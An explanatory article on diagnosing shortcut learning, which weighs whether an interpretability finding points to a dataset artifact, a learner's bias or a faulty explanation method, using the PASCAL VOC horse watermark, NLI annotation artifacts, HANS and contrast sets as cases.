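# Telling model flaws from dataset flaws when interpretability finds a shortcut

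## What it means to blame the data, the learner or the explanation

Training examples often contain more than one clue to the right answer. A *shortcut* is a cue that a model uses because it predicts the label in the training data, even though the task is about something else. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, describe shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under harder conditions, such as real-world use. In one of their examples, a pneumonia detector identified the hospital from a metal token on the X-ray, so it could score well by using that hospital's pneumonia rate while learning little about pneumonia. A review, *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models*, finds the same pattern in fields as different as language models, which pick up on the wording of prompts, and networked sensors, whose noise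 reveals the answer.

When an interpretability tool indicates that a model relies on a shortcut, the fault may lie in the training data, in the way the model learns, or in the tool, which can report a dependence that does not exist. These faults need very different repairs, so someone who cleans a dataset because of a misleading heatmap wastes their time.

### The horse photographs

A well-documented case comes from PASCAL VOC, a series of competitions in which programs had to recognise twenty kinds of object in photographs. The organisers gathered the pictures automatically from the photo-sharing site Flickr, where pictures of horses very often carried a copyright watermark, according to *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019). The 2007 edition holds 9,963 images, more than people usually look through, and nobody noticed the watermark for almost a decade. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen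 and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, found it on about 20 per cent of the horse images, at the bottom or bottom left.

Lapuschkin, Binder and colleagues made the discovery three years earlier, in *Analyzing Classifiers* (2016), which compared two image classifiers. One was a Fisher-vector classifier, an older design that describes small patches of a picture by their edges, summarises how those descriptions differ from those of typical patches, and feeds the summary to a linear classifier. The other was a deep neural network. The two scored almost the same on horses, with 80.45 and 81.60 respectively in average precision, a score out of 100 for how reliably a classifier ranks pictures of horses above other pictures. Such a close result was unusual. On sheep, for example, the network led by 74.04 to 49.58.

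The researchers used layer-wise relevance propagation to find out what each classifier's output was based on. This method gives each pixel a relevance score so that the scores add up to the classifier's output, R₁ + R₂ + … + R_d = f(x). The calculation starts at the output and works backwards. If unit i contributed z_ij to unit j in the next layer, then i receives the share z_ij / Σ_k z_kj of j's relevance, where the sum runs over all the units that fed j. The final scores form a heatmap when drawn over the picture. The network's heatmap showed relevance on the horse and rider, while the Fisher-vector classifier's showed nearly all of it on the tag in the bottom-left corner.

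A heatmap is only a calculation about a model, so Lapuschkin and colleagues also edited the pictures. When they cut the tag out of a horse photograph, the Fisher-vector classifier no longer recognised the horse, while the network's output stayed virtually the same. They then pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car on a green meadow, and the Fisher-vector classifier detected a horse. Together, these edits are strong evidence that this classifier used the tag. The pasting test was limited, though, because it used one car picture and only one of the two classifiers. The meadow may also have contributed, and a single picture can't show whether the tag would have had the same effect on a car in a car park.

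They called the behaviour a "Clever Hans" effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic around 1900 but was responding to his questioners' faces. Steinmann and colleagues (2024) recount in *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* that Hans could not answer when he could not see them, which is the same kind of evidence as cutting out the tag.

The tag cannot have been the Fisher-vector classifier's only cue, since four fifths of the horse pictures lack it. When Lapuschkin and colleagues sorted the heatmaps into clusters, they found four patterns: horse and rider, hurdles and other riding equipment, the tag in upright pictures, and the tag in wide ones. In the 2016 study, Lapuschkin and colleagues also divided the average relevance outside the object's bounding box by the average inside it. For the Fisher-vector classifier, this ratio was 1.08 on boats, where the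 heat lay on the water, and only 0.40 on horses, lower than for chairs or potted plants. The ratio alone would not have revealed the classifier's use of the tag, because a small tag on a fifth of the pictures hardly changes an average.

The two classifiers learned from different pictures, so comparing them cannot show that deep networks are immune to the tag. The Fisher-vector classifier learned from VOC 2007. The network learned first from ImageNet, a much larger collection whose thousand classes include zebras and sorrel horses, and then from VOC 2012. It also received its pictures at a lower resolution.

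The researchers explain the difference by several of these factors at once. The Fisher-vector pipeline computes a separate summary for each of eight regions of the picture, so a linear classifier can easily put its weight on one corner. VOC 2007 is small and lacks variety. Pretraining on ImageNet had already given the network filters that respond to animals. These explanations are all plausible, but the comparison doesn't separate the effects of the different factors.

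Later work makes the immunity doubtful. In *How Much Can I Trust You?*, Bykov, Müller and colleagues (2020) trained a VGG16 deep network on VOC 2007 itself. They computed many heatmaps of the same horse picture, each with different random units of the network switched off, and the tag kept positive relevance in at least 95 per cent of them. The result is therefore unlikely to be a fluke of a single heatmap, but it could still come from an error common to all of them. *Explainable Deep One-Class Classification* (2020) describes a deep model that learned to separate VOC horse pictures from ImageNet pictures, and its heatmaps marked the tag too. These results give good reason to suspect that deep networks also rely on the tag, but neither paper reports a test on edited pictures like the one that showed the Fisher-vector classifier did.

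### Association, reliance and reported reliance

The horse case involves three quantities that are easy to confuse.

*Association* is a property of the data. A cue is associated with a label when the label is more or less likely with the cue than without it. In symbols, P(horse | tag) differs from P(horse | no tag). Anyone can check this by counting pictures, without training a model. The association is a *dataset artifact* if the cue is irrelevant to the task and the association comes from how people collected or labelled the data.

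*Reliance* is a property of a trained model. A model relies on a cue if its output changes when somebody adds or removes the cue and holds everything else fixed. Measuring reliance requires a *counterfactual edit*, a minimal change to an input that alters one property and keeps the rest. Steinmann and colleagues similarly say that a spurious correlation exists in the data, and that a shortcut appears only when a model bases its decisions on that correlation.

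*Reported reliance* is the importance an explanation method assigns to the cue. It depends on the method as well as the model and the input, so it can be wrong.

An example with invented numbers shows how flaws in the data, the learner and the explanation differ. Suppose a collection of 5,000 photographs contains 500 of horses, and a copyright tag appears on 100 of the horse pictures and on no others. The tag therefore perfectly predicts a horse in this collection, although only 10 per cent of all the pictures show one. Two classifiers, A and B, are trained on the collection. When an experimenter pastes the tag onto 200 pictures of cars, A's classification changes for 120 of them and B's for 4. An attribution map highlights the tag for both classifiers.

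The data contain the association, whichever classifier is examined. Pasting in the tag flips 60 per cent of A's verdicts, so A relies on it. The rate for B is 2 per cent, and even that may overstate B's reliance, because a pasted tag also covers whatever was underneath. The natural control is a blank patch of the same size. If the patch flips 3 of B's verdicts, the tag itself accounts for about one picture in 200. The map is therefore right about A and gives a false alarm for B. It could also miss a real shortcut by leaving the tag unmarked for A. Counting both kinds of error requires models whose reliance is already known, so researchers plant shortcuts on purpose.

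Ordinary test accuracy would not have separated A from B. Experimenters usually split one collection at random into a training part and a test part, so the test pictures carry the tag as often as the training pictures do. Suppose A and B are tested on 500 new horse pictures from the same source, 100 of them tagged (the numbers are again invented). A recognises all 100 tagged horses and 320 of the other 400. B recognises 84 of the tagged horses and 336 of the others, so both score 84 per cent. If the experimenters then paint out the tags and A recognises only 40 of the 100 horses that had one, A's score, which the tags had raised, falls to 72 per cent, while B's stays the same.

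Geirhos and colleagues trained a simple network to tell stars from moons, with every star at the top right or bottom left of the picture and every moon at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules solve this problem: go by shape, count the white pixels (the moons are smaller), or go by position. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when the researchers moved the objects around, so it had learned position. Test scores can't distinguish the three rules as long as the test pictures come from the same distribution as the training pictures.

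Researchers use several explanation methods to look for what the score doesn't show. *Attribution maps*, such as the heatmaps above, score each part of an input by its contribution to the output. A *linear probe* is a simple classifier that a researcher trains on a model's internal activations to detect a concept. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain information about the concept, but the model may not use it. A *sparse autoencoder (SAE) feature* is a direction in those activations, found by a second network that learns to rebuild the activations from a few active parts. Someone then has to work out what the feature represents.

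*Training-example ranking*, also called data attribution, estimates which training examples caused a given behaviour. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) cites a test by Koh and Liang, who flipped the labels of 10 per cent of the training examples and showed that such a ranking helped to find the flipped labels. *Ablation* means switching off part of the model and recording how the output changes. It comes closest to measuring reliance because it changes the model directly, although the part switched off may have functions other than carrying the cue.

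### Changing one thing at a time

The *learner* is everything that shapes the model except the task data: the architecture, the loss that training minimises, the optimiser, the augmentation of the inputs, any pretraining and the random seed. A learner has an *inductive bias*, a tendency to arrive at one solution rather than others that fit the training data equally well. Geirhos and colleagues count the training data among the sources of this bias. It is still useful in practice to separate the data from the learner, because someone can change one without changing the other.

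When a tool reports that a model uses a cue, researchers can change the data, the learner or the explanation while holding the other two fixed, and see whether the reliance, or the report of it, disappears.

- **Change the explanation.** Keep the trained model and check the report against edited inputs, or against a different method. If adding and removing the tag leaves the output alone, the report was a false alarm.
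- **Change the data.** Keep the learner and the explanation method, paint out the tags (or put them on pictures of every class), and train again. If the reliance disappears, the data were responsible.
- **Change the learner.** Keep the tagged pictures and train with another architecture, loss or pretraining. If the reliance disappears, the learner was responsible.

It makes sense to check the explanation first. Editing a few hundred inputs takes much less work than retraining, and if the model doesn't actually rely on the shortcut, there is no cause to trace.

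On this approach, to assign blame is to name a change that would remove the problem, so the data and the learner can both be responsible for the same shortcut. In the stars and moons example, an experimenter could place the objects at random, or keep the pictures and use a convolutional network, which applies the same filters everywhere in the image and, according to Geirhos and colleagues, could not take this shortcut by design. Either change works, and there is no further fact about whether the data or the learner was really to blame.

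Pretraining aside, a model can learn a shortcut only if the association is in its training data, so the data can always be blamed, and blaming it is not very informative. It is often more useful to ask whether another reasonable learner would have avoided the shortcut on the same data. In *Analyzing Classifiers*, Lapuschkin and colleagues advise anyone who finds a heatmap that reveals a shortcut to select another model, or to extend the dataset until the artifact can no longer support the decision.

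*Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020) sorts bugs by whether they enter through the training data, the model's parameters or the inputs at test time. It classes spurious correlations as data contamination. This works well for building tests with a known fault, but it doesn't easily cover a learner that picks the spurious cue when a better one was available.

The deep network in the horse study had its own shortcut, which shows why the learner needs a separate entry. The network accepts only square pictures, so the researchers had padded the borders by repeating the edge pixels. On photographs of aeroplanes this mostly produced plain blue strips, which the network learned to use as a sign of an aeroplane. Lapuschkin and colleagues missed this when they inspected the heatmaps by eye, and found it only by clustering them. When they changed the style of padding, the network's output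 changed strongly. The strips came from the preprocessing, which belongs to the learner, but they indicated aeroplanes only because of the data, in which photographs of aeroplanes tend to have sky at the edges.

Preprocessing can also keep a model from using a shortcut in the dataset. In ImageNet, many pictures of cartons carry watermarks in Chinese characters, and *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (2022) reports that a VGG16 network uses them to recognise cartons. The carton pictures often have a web domain or a timestamp in the bottom-right corner as well, but the paper considers it unlikely that models use those, because the usual preprocessing crops each picture to its centre and removes the corner. This argument rests on how the pipeline works, not on an experiment, but it is a good one because the model never receives the cue, even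 though the association is still in the files.

### When the cue may be legitimate

A fourth possibility is that the cue is fair to use, or that the task isn't specified well enough to tell whether it is. No change to the data, learner or explanation would address this.

The copyright tag is an easy case because everyone agrees that a watermark has no bearing on whether an animal is a horse. Even so, Lapuschkin and colleagues concede that inferring a horse from the tag is perfectly valid within the world the dataset portrays. Boats are a harder case. The Fisher-vector classifier recognised them by the water underneath and predicted "aeroplane" for a shipwreck on land, but boats do float on water, so the association didn't come from careless data collection. Steinmann and colleagues call such cues world-induced, as opposed to sampling-induced cues like a photographer's tag. Their recurring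 example is a classifier meant to tell waterbirds from landbirds, where the same pictures and labels could serve two different tasks. If the task is to classify by the bird's own characteristics, the background is a spurious cue, but if the task is to classify by habitat, the background is the relevant cue and the plumage is spurious.

Steinmann and colleagues point out that most training sets supply images and labels without defining the class. Geirhos and colleagues write that the intended solution is "clearly in the eye of the beholder", though they add that people often have clear expectations. The hurdles in the horse pictures are a less clear case, because a hurdle is decent evidence of a horse for somebody sorting sports photographs but worthless for somebody counting animals in a field.

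Before assigning blame, one has to ask the people who set the task whether they would want the answer to change when the cue changes. If they disagree or never considered the question, no experiment on the model will settle it, and the task description needs to change.

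## Sentence-pair inference: cues in the data that only some models use

In natural language inference, a program reads two sentences, a *premise* and a *hypothesis*, and decides how the hypothesis relates to the premise. The right answer is "entailment" if the premise makes the hypothesis true, "contradiction" if it makes it false, and "neutral" if it leaves the matter open. If the premise is "A man is asleep on a bench," then "Somebody is resting" is an entailment, "The man has had a long day" is neutral, and "The man is running" is a contradiction. Working out the answer properly requires reading both sentences.

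Much of the research uses two large English collections. The Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI) has about 570,000 pairs, and its premises are captions of Flickr photographs. The Multi-Genre Natural Language Inference corpus (MNLI) has about 393,000 training pairs, with premises from fiction, letters, telephone conversations and other sources. For both, crowdworkers read a premise and wrote three hypotheses, one for each label.

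### What the crowdworkers gave away

*Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) reports that a simple word-counting classifier, given the hypotheses without the premises, labelled 67.0 per cent of SNLI's test pairs correctly. Always choosing the most common label scores 34.3 per cent. On MNLI's two test sets, the classifier scored 53.9 and 52.3 per cent, against about 35 per cent for the most common label. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2018) reports results for a neural network given only the hypotheses from ten datasets. The network reached 69.0 per cent on SNLI and beat the most-common-label score on six of the ten datasets.

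The crowdworkers had many sentences to write and seem to have fallen into habits. For a true (entailed) hypothesis, they replaced a specific word with a general one, such as "dog" with "animal". For one that might be true (neutral), they added a reason or a purpose. For a false (contradictory) one, they wrote "no" or "nobody", or said the people in the picture were asleep, which contradicts almost any activity. Cats are also common in contradictions, probably because many of the photographs show dogs. Length also differs by label. The median neutral hypothesis in SNLI has nine words, while 60 per cent of the entailed ones have seven or fewer.

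Gururangan and colleagues trace some of this to the instructions. The worked example for SNLI gave "There are animals outdoors" as a sentence entailed by a description of two dogs running through a field, and "animal" and "outdoors" are among the five words most typical of entailment in SNLI. This is good circumstantial evidence, but they left the direct test, collecting the data again with different instructions, to future work. Poliak and colleagues found no general trend across ways of building a dataset. Their hypothesis-only network made its largest gains on the two datasets where people wrote the hypotheses, but it also beat the best published system, by 86.6 to 80.6, on a dataset that a program had generated from older annotations.

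*Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports that hypothesis-only classifiers also do well when language models write the pairs instead of crowdworkers. Classifiers trained on these pairs did much better on other language models' sentences than on SNLI, so different language models may produce similar patterns.

### Why the cue does not settle what the model does

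Gururangan and colleagues concluded that the leading models of the time relied heavily on these artifacts. They split the test pairs into an "easy" set that their hypothesis-only classifier got right and a "hard" set that it got wrong. The best of three full models scored 93.4 per cent on SNLI's easy set and 72.7 per cent on the hard one.

The gap is large, but some pairs may be easier for any reader, with or without artifacts. The hard pairs are by definition the ones the hypothesis-only classifier gets wrong, so a model that gets 72.7 per cent of them right is doing much more than repeating that classifier's answers.

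The hypothesis-only classifier sees only the hypothesis, so its score measures the association between hypotheses and labels in the data. It doesn't show what a model that reads both sentences relies on. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, compare this to teaching a person from examples that allow cheating. A student who can't see the premises has to use the artifacts, but one who sees everything may still learn to do the task the right way.

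They tested this on RoBERTa, a neural network pretrained on a large body of text. They chose pairs that either a RoBERTa given only the hypothesis or a simple word-counting model got right, kept the hypothesis, and rewrote the premise so that the correct answer changed. In one pair, the hypothesis was that a little girl is riding her ox in a desert. In the original premise, she was walking the ox through a green field, which contradicts the hypothesis. In the new premise, she was riding it across the Sahara.

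On 300 edited SNLI pairs, the full RoBERTa gave the new correct answer for 73 per cent on average. A model that went by the hypothesis alone would have kept its old answer and got nearly all of them wrong. Srikanth and Rudinger describe the accuracy as consistently above 70 per cent, but it was only 42 per cent when the answer changed from neutral to entailment. Perhaps the extra details typical of neutral hypotheses kept RoBERTa's answer at "neutral", though the score doesn't show which wrong answer it gave. Even with this exception, the results fit well with their conclusion that hypothesis-only scores are "agnostic warning signs".

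Writing such edits by hand is slow. Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, automated the idea by swapping in a premise from a random other pair. The two sentences then almost always have nothing to do with each other, so the right answer is "neutral". The researchers took the pairs that a model had labelled something other than neutral and counted how often the swap changed its answer. (They left out SNLI, where so many captions mention a man or a woman that "neutral" was correct for only 70 per cent of the swaps they checked.)

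MNLI and the reading-comprehension dataset SQuAD2.0 both contain strong artifacts, but the models trained on them behave quite differently. Models trained on MNLI changed their answer for between 46.9 and 81.8 per cent of the swaps, depending on the model. In the remaining cases they still predicted entailment or contradiction between unrelated sentences, which is direct evidence that they relied on the hypothesis. On SQuAD2.0, a model given only part of the input also scored very highly, but every full model changed its answer for at least 97 per cent of the swaps.

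The researchers then added mismatched pairs with the label "neutral" to MNLI's training set. The share of swaps on which the T5-large model changed its answer rose from 71.5 to 99.7 per cent. Its accuracy on the standard test stayed at 89.3 per cent, so that test did not show the improvement.

### Word overlap and the luck of the seed

A random premise rarely shares many words with the hypothesis, so Elazar and colleagues point out that a model that relies only on shared words would pass their test. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) built a test set for this kind of shortcut. HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems) contains 30,000 pairs generated from templates, and every word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise. The hypothesis follows from the premise in half of the pairs.

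The templates target three rules of thumb, each a special case of the one before:

- The premise entails any hypothesis made of its words. This fails for "The doctor was paid by the actor" and "The doctor paid the actor".
- The premise entails any unbroken run of its words. This fails for "The doctor near the actor danced" and "The actor danced".
- The premise entails any complete phrase or clause within it. This fails for "If the artist slept, the actor ran" and "The artist slept".

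McCoy and colleagues tested four models trained on MNLI, including BERT, RoBERTa's predecessor. All four were nearly perfect on pairs where the rules of thumb give the right answer, but mostly scored below 10 per cent where the rules fail, although guessing would give 50. BERT scored 0 per cent on pairs that swap subject and object, such as "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge". Crowdworkers scored about the same on both kinds of pair, 75 and 77 per cent, so a difference in difficulty alone doesn't explain the gap in the models' scores.

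"Right for the Wrong Reasons" considers whether the architecture or the training set is to blame, and presents evidence for both. MNLI contains 2,158 pairs that support the overlap rule and only 261 that contradict it. Adding 30,000 HANS-like pairs to the training data, an increase of about 8 per cent, led most of the models to do very well on HANS. But among models trained on the same MNLI data, one that receives each sentence as a grammatical tree did markedly better on two of the three rules than two simpler models. MNLI must therefore contain some evidence against those two rules, and only some models pick it up.

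The added data may also have taught BERT a new shortcut. When the researchers withheld some of the templates from the additions, BERT scored 0 per cent on passive sentences whose hypothesis does follow, probably because it had learned from the remaining passive examples that passives never entail anything.

Models with the same architecture and training dataset can still differ in how much they rely on a cue. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained BERT on MNLI 100 times from the same pretrained weights. The runs differed only in the order of the examples and the random starting weights of the small classifier on top. All 100 scored between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent on MNLI's development set. On the HANS pairs where the overlap rule fails, they scored from 5 to 55 per cent, and on subject-object swaps from 0 to 66 per cent.

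The counts in MNLI help to explain this. The 261 contradicting pairs are less than 0.1% of the training set, so a model can get all of them wrong with almost no effect on its overall training performance. McCoy and colleagues suggest that training can reach many equally good solutions and that chance decides which one it reaches. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), later work on the same 100 models found that the models that handle overlap well and the models that handle it poorly are in separate low-loss regions of the space of possible weights.

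A shortcut in one trained model is therefore weak evidence that the architecture is at fault. The seed counts as part of the learner, but it isn't a design flaw. It is more useful to say that the data didn't determine whether the model would learn the shortcut, and the learner had no strong bias either way.

### Taking the cues out one rule at a time

The studies so far started from cues researchers had already thought of. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) automated the search for cues and then tested each one on trained models.

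GPT-4o was shown 5,000 MNLI training pairs in small batches, without labels, and asked for surface patterns unrelated to the task. It had to write each pattern as a line of code that returns true or false for any pair, for example by checking whether the hypothesis contains a word from a list of negations. Such a rule makes it unambiguous whether a pair contains the cue. GPT-4o proposed 625 rules, and 172 remained after duplicates and faulty code were removed.

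The next step measured association with an odds ratio. If p₁ is the share of a label among pairs with the cue and p₀ its share among pairs without it, then

OR = [p₁ / (1 − p₁)] / [p₀ / (1 − p₀)].

Ravuru and Srivastava kept the ten highest-ranked rules among those whose odds ratio was at least 1.5 and statistically significant in one part of the sample, and again in a held-out part. Without the replication, a search through hundreds of rules would turn up some that fit by luck. The final rule with the highest odds ratio covers pairs with "always", "all" or "every" in the premise and "never", "none" or "no" in the hypothesis. About 83 per cent of these pairs are contradictions (odds of 5 to 1), compared with about a third of other pairs (odds of 1 to 2), so the odds ratio is 10.

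To test reliance, GPT-4o rewrote pairs to remove the cue while keeping the correct label. The rule itself checked that the cue had gone, and a second language model, Qwen3-32B, judged the label without knowing what it was supposed to be. The researchers then compared the trained model's probability for the associated label before and after the edit:

Δp = p(label | edited pair) − p(label | original pair).

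A cue counted as used if Δp averaged below −3 percentage points and the drop was statistically significant. By this standard, BERT used nine of the ten cues and RoBERTa used six. Each model used the same cues across all three of its seeds.

| Cue | Label | Odds ratio | Pairs tested | Average Δp for BERT (points) | Used by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | entailment | 3.49 | 106 | −15.0 | both |
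| Over 50% of words shared | entailment | 3.18 | 188 | −13.2 | both |
| Over 40% overlap of vocabulary | entailment | 3.08 | 141 | −11.4 | both |
| Negation in hypothesis | contradiction | 2.86 | 421 | −7.9 | both |
| "Never", "nothing" etc. in one sentence only | contradiction | 5.58 | 152 | −8.6 | both |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as premise | neutral | 3.26 | 93 | −11.1 | both |
| "There", "is" etc. in premise, "no" or "none" in hypothesis | contradiction | 5.39 | 78 | −6.8 | BERT |
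| "And" or "but" in premise, "never" or "always" in hypothesis | contradiction | 3.35 | 75 | −6.7 | BERT |
| Absolute words of opposite meaning | contradiction | 8.05 | 47 | −10.1 | BERT |
| "Always", "all" or "every" against "never", "none" or "no" | contradiction | 10.01 | 27 | −7.4 | neither |

The last row is a poor example of a strong association that no model uses, though Ravuru and Srivastava present it as one. Removing the cue lowered BERT's probability by 7.4 points, more than for two cues that passed the test, so BERT may well use it. The cue failed because there were only 27 distinct pairs, and the researchers' own calculation gives a test of that size a 34 per cent chance of detecting such an effect. The odds ratio is also unreliable, since the published percentages imply that the held-back sample contained only about six pairs with the cue, five of them contradictions.

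The count of nine against six also makes the two models look more different than they are. Three of the rules measure word overlap, six detect negations or absolute words, and one compares lengths. Both models relied on at least one rule of each kind.

The overlap cues produced the largest drops, but those drops may have another cause. An editor has to rephrase most of a sentence to get down to two shared words, and a loose paraphrase is harder to recognise as following from the premise, whatever the model relies on. An equally heavy rewrite that leaves the overlap unchanged would be the natural control, like the blank patch in the watermark example.

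Some edits also shift the correct label. A reviewer checked 50 of the edited inference pairs and found that, on a strict count, the label had shifted in 5, typically towards "neutral". A model should lower its probability for the old label in those cases. If each shift lowered that probability by 80 points, one in ten would lower the average by 8 points, as much as several of the drops in the table.

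The comparison between the models is more convincing because both received the same edited pairs. On the three cues that only BERT used, RoBERTa's output shifted by less than 3 points on average, and it should have shifted more if the edits had often changed the right answer. Both models learned from the same MNLI data, so the difference must come from something else about the models or their training. Pretraining is the obvious candidate because RoBERTa's was more extensive, but the two models also trained with different batch sizes.

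Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge two limits of the method. A cue has to be expressible as a rule, so the search can't find shortcuts based on topic or style. When several cues occur together, the edit removes them together, so Δp is an upper bound on each cue's contribution. In one pair, about temples in Nepal, a single rewrite removed four cues.

The same rewrite shows how narrow a rule can be. The original hypothesis denied that the temples may take a certain form because "no one" knows how to build it, and the new one states that they "cannot" because the style is "unknown". The rule's list of negations contains "can't" but not "cannot", so the rule treats the new sentence as free of negation. BERT could depend on negation in general and still show little change after such an edit.

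### Sentiment words, insults and identities

Ravuru and Srivastava ran the same procedure on two collections of film reviews, SST-2 and IMDB, where the task is to tell positive reviews from negative ones. The search found words such as "terrible" and "superb", with average odds ratios of about 5. They could test five rules on SST-2 and eight on IMDB, because the cues for those rules appeared in enough reviews. The test classified BERT as relying on none of them, and its predicted probability changed by less than 1 point on average.

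The researchers expected this. In their view, sentiment words correlate with the label because they are what the task measures, whereas word overlap is logically independent of whether one sentence follows from another. *Less Learn Shortcut* (Du, Yan and colleagues, 2022) starts from the opposite principle, taken from earlier work, that no single word should carry information about the label, so any correlation between a word and the label is spurious. This seems too strict for sentiment. Calling a film terrible expresses an opinion of it, and few people who commission a sentiment classifier would want it to ignore that word.

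So the words are probably legitimate evidence, but the null result doesn't prove it. The edits had to keep the label, so a negative review without "terrible" still contained other signs that it was negative. IMDB reviews average 231 words, so even a crude classifier that adds up positive and negative words would hardly change its output when one of them disappears. The test shows that BERT doesn't need those particular words, but it can't distinguish a model that understands reviews from one that adds up such words. It also used only one model and one seed.

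Another of the researchers' experiments suggests that BERT does depend on the eight IMDB cues. When they erased the directions associated with those cues from its internal activations, accuracy fell from 92 to 72 per cent. The erasure may have removed much else, but the drop is hard to reconcile with the idea that the model has learned to ignore what these words convey. A more informative edit would replace "terrible" with "superb" and change the right answer, as contrast sets do.

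Their results on toxic comments make the null result even harder to interpret. CivilComments is a large collection of online comments labeled for toxicity and for mentions of eight demographic identities. The search found ten cues, six of which contain identity terms such as words for religions or ethnic groups. Removing the cues lowered the probability of "toxic" by 24 to 67 points, and both BERT and RoBERTa relied on all ten. When the edits to BERT's inputs had to remove one cue and leave the others, nine of the ten still passed.

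The largest drop came from insults such as "idiot" and "stupid". Insults signal toxicity much as "terrible" signals a bad review, so if sentiment words fail the test because recognizing them is the task, insults should have failed it too. The difference may be that insults are less redundant, since a short comment without its insult often has little left that looks toxic. Either way, this kind of test can't show whether a cue is legitimate.

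The answer is clearer for identity terms, because hardly anyone wants a filter that treats a comment as toxic for mentioning Muslims or gay people. The usual measure is worst-group accuracy, which is accuracy on the combination of label and identity where the model does worst. RoBERTa has no advantage on this measure, scoring 55.7 per cent to BERT's 59.0. On HANS, RoBERTa scored higher, with 74.5 per cent to BERT's 52.4.

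Ravuru and Srivastava conclude that stronger pretraining stops a model from relying on the overlap shortcut but not on the link between identity and toxicity. This is plausible, because training on more text should teach a model that word order matters but gives it no obvious reason to separate a group's name from the hostility that often surrounds it online. The explanation is tentative with only two models, but the reversal shows that how well a model avoids one shortcut is a poor guide to how well it avoids another. Retraining only the last layer on balanced groups brought both models to about 72 per cent, so the shortcut could be at least partly corrected in both.

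### What an audit of the data can support

A study of the training data, with its odds ratios and hypothesis-only scores, gives an overseer enough reason to distrust the benchmark even without access to the trained model. If a program can score 67 per cent without reading the premise, a high score on test pairs from the same source doesn't establish that a model can do inference. The study also provides a list of cues to edit once the model is available. Ravuru and Srivastava, who had no model to test, produced such a list by searching human preference data.

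It could also justify changing the data before training, if done carefully. Gururangan and colleagues warn that deleting every contradiction containing "no" would create a new artifact, because the word would then appear mostly in neutral and entailed pairs. They suggest balancing cues across the labels instead.

The study doesn't show that a particular model relies on any of the cues. A strong association can exist whether or not a model relies on the cue, as MNLI and SQuAD2.0 show. A weak association is somewhat more informative. Elazar and colleagues found that where the partial-input model beat the score from always guessing the most common label by less than 10 points, nearly all the full models responded properly to swapped inputs. But a weak association is reassuring only about the cues the audit looked for. No hypothesis-only score would have revealed the word-overlap shortcut, because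 detecting it requires both sentences.

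## Contrast sets: small edits that change the right answer

Ravuru and Srivastava's edits removed a cue and kept the right answer the same. To build a *contrast set*, someone instead takes a test item and makes small edits that usually change the right answer but keep most of the wording, and so most of the possible cues. A model that relies on those cues will repeat its old answer and get the edited item wrong.

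In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) built contrast sets for ten existing datasets. The editors were language researchers who knew the datasets well and in most cases had created them. They wrote between 150 and 994 new items per dataset, without checking them against a model as they wrote, so that the items wouldn't target one model's weaknesses. A typical edit took one to three minutes, so a thousand items took about a week of one person's work.

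### One sentence, two edits

The task in the MATRES dataset is to decide which of two events in a news sentence happened first. In one of its sentences, "Colonel Collins followed a normal progression once she was picked as a NASA astronaut," the picking came first. One edit reverses the answer by replacing "once" with "before". Another moves the "once" clause to the front of the sentence, which doesn't change the answer.

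Suppose one model orders events as the text mentions them, and another places getting picked before progressing, whatever the sentence says.

| Version | What came first | Answer by order of mention | Answer by usual order of events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | picked | followed (wrong) | picked |
| "Once" clause moved to the front | picked | picked | picked |
| "Before" instead of "once" | followed | followed | picked (wrong) |

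Each model gets two of the three versions right, an accuracy of 67 per cent. *Contrast consistency*, a stricter measure, is the share of sets in which a model gets the original and every edit right. Both models score zero on it here.

Gardner and colleagues tested one model per dataset, each at or near the best performance of the time. All ten did worse on the edited items. These are seven of the results, on scales from 0 to 100:

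| Dataset | Task | Original items | Edited items | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | Is a film review positive or negative? | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 |
| PERSPECTRUM | Is a statement for or against a claim? | 90.3 | 85.7 | 78.8 |
| BoolQ | Yes-or-no questions about a paragraph | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0 |
| DROP | Questions that need counting, sorting or arithmetic | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 |
| NLVR2 | Is a sentence true of two photographs? | 76.4 | 61.1 | 30.1 |
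| MATRES | Which event happened first? | 73.2 | 63.3 | 40.6 |
| English parsing | Which word does a prepositional phrase belong to? | 64.7 | 46.0 | 17.3 |

The consistency scores aren't comparable across datasets, because a set with more edits is harder to get entirely right. BoolQ has almost five edits per set and IMDb has one.

The parsing result is the most revealing. In "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the phrase beginning with "with" belongs to "talks". In the edited version, "They demanded talks with great urgency", it belongs to "demanded". The reported percentages imply that, across 150 such pairs, the parser got 97 originals and 69 edited sentences right, but only 26 complete pairs. If its errors on the two versions had been unrelated, it would have got about 45 pairs right. Instead, it got exactly one version right in 114 pairs, which is what happens when a parser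 attaches the phrase to the same word regardless of what the phrase contains. Gardner and colleagues also conclude that the parser has a fixed preference for each combination of verb, noun and preposition.

### What a drop does and doesn't establish

The edited items might simply be harder. To check this, researchers who hadn't written the edits answered at least 100 items before and after editing in each of four datasets. Their scores fell by 0.4 points on IMDb, 1.2 on PERSPECTRUM and 3.0 on ROPES, a dataset about applying scientific passages to new situations. On Quoref, which tests whether readers can work out whom a pronoun refers to, their scores fell by 6.8 points and the model's by 15.1, so harder items may account for part of the model's drop.

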